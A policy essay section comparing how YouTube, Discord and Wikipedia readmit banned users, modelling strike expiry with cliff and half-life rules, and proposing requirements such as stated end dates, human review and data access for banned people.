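Companies that decide to end some bans still have to work out how. YouTube, Discord and Wikipedia all let some banned people return, but on very different terms.

### Three services that let people back

For most of its history, YouTube banned creators for life when it closed their channels. On 8 October 2025 it began a pilot that lets some creators request a new channel a year after losing the old one. YouTube excludes people it banned for copyright infringement or under its Creator Responsibility policies, which cover serious misconduct by creators on or off the site. The copyright exclusion probably has more to do with YouTube's legal liability than with the risk these creators pose, because US law shields services from claims over their users' infringement only if they have a policy of terminating repeat infringers.

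Creators apply by logging in to the banned channel on a computer, so people who deleted that channel or their Google account can't apply. Those YouTube accepts have to build an audience from zero and qualify again before they can earn money through its partner programme. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, quotes a YouTube employee as saying that creators who lose the new channel will have no other opportunity to return "at this time".

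YouTube says on its help page that the pilot is gradual and that eligible creators may not see the option yet. The page gives no figures for how many creators have applied, how many YouTube accepted, or how many of those broke the rules again. YouTube presumably has these numbers, and publishing them would help fill the largest gap in the evidence on lifetime bans.

In 2023, the chat service Discord began replacing permanent bans for "many violations" with one-year bans, as PC Gamer's *Discord is moving away from permanent bans* reported. According to Discord's *Remediation*, a first minor violation might bring a warning or a short loss of some features. Someone who keeps breaking the rules loses the account for a month, then for a year, and finally for good. The one-month and one-year penalties end without the person having to apply for reinstatement. Discord still bans people immediately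 for the most harmful violations, including violent extremism and anything that endangers children.

Discord (2024) said it designed the warning system partly for teenagers, who are still learning where the limits are. But the company gives nobody a second chance after extortion or a death threat. If the 16-year-old gamer in the earlier example had threatened to kill someone on Discord, he would still be banned at 26.

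An indefinite block on the English-language Wikipedia has no end date, but editors don't intend it to last forever. A volunteer essay called the standard offer describes how a blocked or banned editor can return. The editor stays away for at least six months without using another account, promises to avoid the behaviour that led to the block, and gives people no extraordinary new reason to object. The essay isn't official policy, and volunteers can refuse the request or attach conditions, such as staying away from a topic the editor used to fight about. Volunteers cannot lift a ban imposed by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site.

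| | YouTube | Discord | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest return | 1 year | 1 month or 1 year, depending on the penalty | 6 months |
| What the person must do | Apply | Wait | Stay away, promise to change and apply |
| What they get back | A new channel with no subscribers | The same account | Usually the same account |
| Who is left out | People banned for copyright infringement or under the Creator Responsibility policies | People banned for the gravest violations or at the end of the ladder | People whom volunteers refuse or the Foundation has banned |

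### Who has to ask, and who has to prove it

Discord's temporary bans also end for people who would never have applied to have them lifted. Michigan's experience with sealing convictions suggests that most people might not apply. Suppose a marketplace has banned 1,000 sellers, 600 of whom have reformed, and they apply at the Michigan rate of 6.5%. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would readmit only 39 of the 600. The application rate would have to be many times higher for most of the reformed sellers to return.

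Automatic expiry also readmits the 400 sellers who haven't reformed. To keep them out, the marketplace has to review cases and decide who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of proof decides cases like Lena's and Marcus's, where the files look the same. YouTube lists the factors it considers when a creator applies, but not what it does when those factors leave it unsure.

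The burden of proof could fall on the company after minor fraud and on the banned person after a credible death threat. Putting it on the banned person would sometimes be unfair to someone who has reformed, so the company should at least explain at the outset what evidence it would accept.

Wikipedia's standard offer advises banned editors to contribute to other Wikimedia projects while they wait, such as the image library or the dictionary, and warns that many requests to return have failed because the person did nothing but wait. An editor who spends six months working peacefully with other volunteers builds a record in a place where they could have misbehaved. Most companies have no equivalent. A banned driver might offer a reference from a delivery firm, but the company would have to trust it, and a driver every firm had turned away would have none.

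### How long a ban should last

A penalty of the same length for everyone is easy to announce and hard to apply unfairly. YouTube makes every eligible creator wait a year before applying, and considers severity only when it decides on the application. Discord instead has internal rules that rank violations by severity and match each to a consequence, so employees don't choose punishments case by case.

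The evidence for varying a penalty's length by offence and history is stronger than the evidence for any particular length. Risk fell more slowly after violent crimes than after property crimes, and much more slowly for people with long records. On Roblox, longer suspensions reduced reoffending only slightly. A service could reasonably start with short penalties and lengthen them for people who reoffend, as Discord does.

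Age is harder to use. Laney Cloyd, a policy specialist at Discord, imagined a 14-year-old who is suspended for a year for joining in a lot of bullying, and said that someone who returns at 15 "is going to be a different person". But in Blumstein and Nakamura's New York records, people first arrested at 16 took longer to reach the risk level of others their age than people first arrested at 20. That study concerned crimes such as robbery, so it may have little bearing on bullying in a chat room. Still, it gives Discord a reason to check its own data on whether young people who return after a year behave better.

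### Sudden expiry or gradual decay

Companies that count strikes also have to decide how a strike loses its effect as it ages. Under a *cliff*, a strike counts in full until a set date and then not at all. Facebook's strikes work this way, with a one-year limit. Under *decay*, a strike counts for a little less each day. With a half-life of six months, a strike that is *t* months old counts as 0.5^(*t*/6), which is 1 at first, 0.5 after six months and 0.25 after a year.

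Suppose a discussion site suspends people for as long as their total is above 2. Nadia earns strikes in months 0, 5, 10, 23 and 24. This is what would happen under each rule:

| Month | Event | Total with a one-year cliff | Total with a six-month half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Strike | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Strike | 2 | 1.56 |
| 10 | Strike | 3, suspended | 1.88 |
| 12 | None | 2, suspension ends | 1.49 |
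| 22 | None | 0, cleared | 0.47 |
| 23 | Strike | 1 | 1.42 |
| 24 | Strike | 2 | 2.26, suspended |
| 36 | None | 0, cleared | 0.57 |

The cliff rule suspends Nadia for two months after three violations spread over ten months. The half-life rule doesn't suspend her for those, but it does suspend her for about a month when she breaks the rules twice in quick succession a year later. By then her first three strikes have expired under the cliff rule, but they still add up to about 0.4 under the half-life rule.

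A decaying total never reaches zero, so the site needs a threshold at which it treats someone as clear. If the threshold is 0.25, a single strike stops counting after a year under either rule. After all five strikes, Nadia is clear in month 36 under the cliff and in month 43 under the half-life.

People can exploit both rules. Under the cliff, Nadia could harass someone twice in one day, wait a year for both strikes to expire, and do it again the next day without being suspended. Under the half-life, she would be suspended the second time, because the first two strikes would still count as 0.5 and bring her total to 2.5. But she could break a rule once every six months indefinitely, since her total would approach 2 without passing it. In the long run, each rule allows two violations a year. The cliff lets people commit both at once every year, which is worse if a burst of abuse hurts the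 victim more than the same messages spread over a year.

The sooner violations expire, the more of them a person can commit without reaching the threshold for a ban. A YouTube channel can be terminated if it gets three strikes within 90 days, according to *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations* (Hutchinson, 2026). Someone who timed their violations carefully could collect about eight strikes a year without reaching that threshold, although YouTube can also close a channel for one serious violation. According to *Discord Warning System*, an unofficial guide, Discord violations also usually expire after 90 days. If that is right, a person who breaks a minor rule every four months would never have more than one active violation.

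The half-life fits the evidence better, because the risk of reoffending usually falls fastest at first and then more slowly. The cliff is easier to explain, because anyone can plan around "This strike expires on 3 March" but not around a total of 1.42. A site that used decay could tell people the date from which one more strike would no longer suspend them. After her third strike, Nadia would have to wait about five and a half months. The site should also delete each strike after a fixed period, so that a tiny fraction of it doesn't stay on file forever. A strike for a serious violation could start at 2 or 3 instead of 1.

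### What a returning person gets back

How much someone loses by starting over depends on the service. PC Gamer pointed out that making a new Discord account and rejoining its communities takes minutes, so a banned person who is willing to evade the ban loses little. On YouTube, most of a channel's value is its audience, so a creator with two million subscribers who returns with none has lost years of work, while one who had 50 has lost almost nothing. Starting over is therefore a much heavier penalty for successful creators, whether or not they behaved worse.

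That may be fair if the audience was part of the danger, as it was in the journalist's case. It makes less sense for someone banned over a few misleading video titles.

In October 2026 YouTube began testing nearly the opposite arrangement for spam. It locks some channels for 30 days instead of closing them immediately. During that time the owner can't upload videos or post comments, but can edit or remove the videos that broke the rules and ask YouTube to review the channel. Oberoi (2026) explains in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* that the owner can also delete every video, which unlocks the channel at once and preserves its subscribers, name and status in the partner programme. Hutchinson adds that an owner who fails the review can still delete every video within the 30 days. Otherwise YouTube closes the channel, though the owner can appeal.

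The lock gives an honest creator who misunderstood the spam rules time to fix the problem. But someone who used spam to gain 100,000 subscribers may not care about the old videos, and can delete them all, keep the subscribers and start posting again that afternoon. YouTube could make this less attractive by suspending the channel's income for a few months or removing subscribers it knows are fake. The current test measures whether people comply with an instruction, which is weak evidence that they will stop spamming.

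Companies can also restore an account in stages. Discord already switches off a teenager's ability to post images after an image violation but leaves the rest of the account working. A similar limit could apply to people returning from a ban for such a violation. A returning driver could start with fewer trips, as Lena could start with a few cheap items.

This kind of probation also needs an end date. If someone is still one mistake away from a lifetime ban after 20 years, their record has made the old penalty permanent. YouTube's rule about second terminations has this flaw, because a creator who returns at 25 and loses the new channel at 45 over something unrelated would have no way back unless YouTube changed the rule.

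### A specification

These requirements follow from the evidence, though some of it is thin:

1. When a company imposes a penalty, it gives the reason and either an end date or the date of the next review.
2. Before banning someone, it tries a penalty that restricts the behaviour in question, unless that would leave somebody in danger.
3. A person reviews the case before any ban without an end date takes effect.
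4. The company re-examines every such ban on a stated date.
5. People can get a copy of their own data while banned.
6. Once a penalty is spent, the company stops using it to score the person.

Giving a reason and a date is the easiest of these, because software can fill in both. The Facebook results on deleted and hidden comments suggest that a penalty may change behaviour only if the person knows about it. Skeadas and colleagues add that people are more likely to read an explanation when it comes with a temporary restriction.

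Explanations for penalties are most likely to fail by being too vague to use. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) describes Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026. By her account, Meta told her only that it "doesn't follow our rules" and closed her appeal within minutes. Precise reasons also create a problem, since a spammer who learns which signal exposed them will change it. A company could name the rule and the post while keeping the signal secret.

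Penalties tied to the behaviour require more engineering, because the company has to build a separate switch for posting, messaging, livestreaming and anything else it might want to restrict. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for lacking such options on Instagram. They are feasible, since Discord puts teenagers who harass people a second time in read-only mode for several hours and lengthens the restriction if they continue.

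Escalating penalties fail when the company restricts the wrong thing, as Meta did with its livestreaming blocks. People can also switch to a second account, as many suspended Roblox users apparently did. The victim may receive another round of messages at each step, so a company should be willing to skip steps when the target is one particular person.

Human review costs more, so the company should limit it to established accounts. Suppose a service closes ten million accounts a year and 5% of them are established. If each review takes ten minutes and a reviewer works 1,800 hours a year, the service needs about 46 reviewers. Skeadas and colleagues suggest considering temporary restrictions while a case is under review, so that a slower process doesn't leave other users exposed.

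Discord had roughly this design in 2026, but it failed. Its software compares uploaded images with known illegal material. According to Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, the software mistook pictures with grids, including chessboards and screenshots from the game *Minecraft*, for such material, and more than 8,000 people lost their accounts. 楊 (2026) explains in *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行*, an article for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, that the software should have paused the person's image uploads until an employee had checked the match, but a bug made it ban the whole account. When employees cleared people, a second bug kept the bans in place.

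The fault had existed since May, and Discord restored the accounts only in July, after users complained publicly. A rule requiring human review therefore does little if the software doesn't act on the result. Discord could have caught the second bug with a daily count of accounts that were still banned after a reviewer had cleared them. That count should always be close to zero. The same check would work for bans past their end date.

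Reviewers can also approve whatever the software recommends. To detect this, a company could mix in cases it knows are innocent and count how many the reviewers reject. Skeadas and colleagues also want companies to publish their AI errors and reversal rates. This would help outsiders, but a reversal rate is hard to interpret on its own.

Scheduled reviews would be rarer, because few bans should be permanent. If a service imposed 20,000 permanent bans a year and each took an hour to review, it would need about 11 people. The evidence doesn't establish when the first review should happen, so the timing is a judgement, but five years seems a sensible default for most of these bans. Two years would be too soon for someone who had planned a murder, and 25 years, the limit mentioned in *Vinter* for life sentences, would be far too long for an Instagram account.

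The bigger problem is that a reviewer with nothing new to read may simply repeat the original decision. Telling people at the start what would count in their favour makes this less likely. So does offering a restricted account where the risk allows it, since a few months of ordinary behaviour would give the next reviewer something to assess.

Giving banned people access to their own data makes a ban less destructive while it lasts, though it doesn't show whether they have reformed. Ault compared losing her accounts to a house fire, because they held two decades of memories. Facebook can keep someone off the site and still let them retrieve their photographs. People in the EU already have a right under the GDPR to a copy of their personal data, and a ban doesn't remove that right. The copy would also help them prepare an appeal.

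Building a download page is easy, but deciding who may use it is harder. If a hacker took over an account and got it banned, the hacker could use the page to download 20 years of the owner's private messages. The company therefore has to check identity, and some rightful owners will fail because they have lost the old phone number or email address. It also has to withhold illegal images, and possibly photographs of a person the banned user stalked.

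The hardest requirement for outsiders to verify is that a spent penalty is removed from later scoring. Discord's *How You Can Appeal Our Actions* says users can view expired violations in their settings, so the company keeps at least some of them. Seeing these violations is useful to users, but it doesn't show them whether later decisions take the violations into account. Even deleting the "previously banned" input may not be enough to remove the penalty's effect, as in the courier example.

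A company can test whether an old ban still affects users' risk scores by comparing returned users with people who have never been banned but whose recent conduct is the same. The comparison group should include some people who were inactive for a year for other reasons. If the returned users still score as riskier on average, the old ban is probably still affecting the score. Correcting this will usually make the score somewhat less accurate, and other users will bear the consequences. For the most serious violations, such as the grooming of children, a company should keep using the record for much longer and tell the person that it does.
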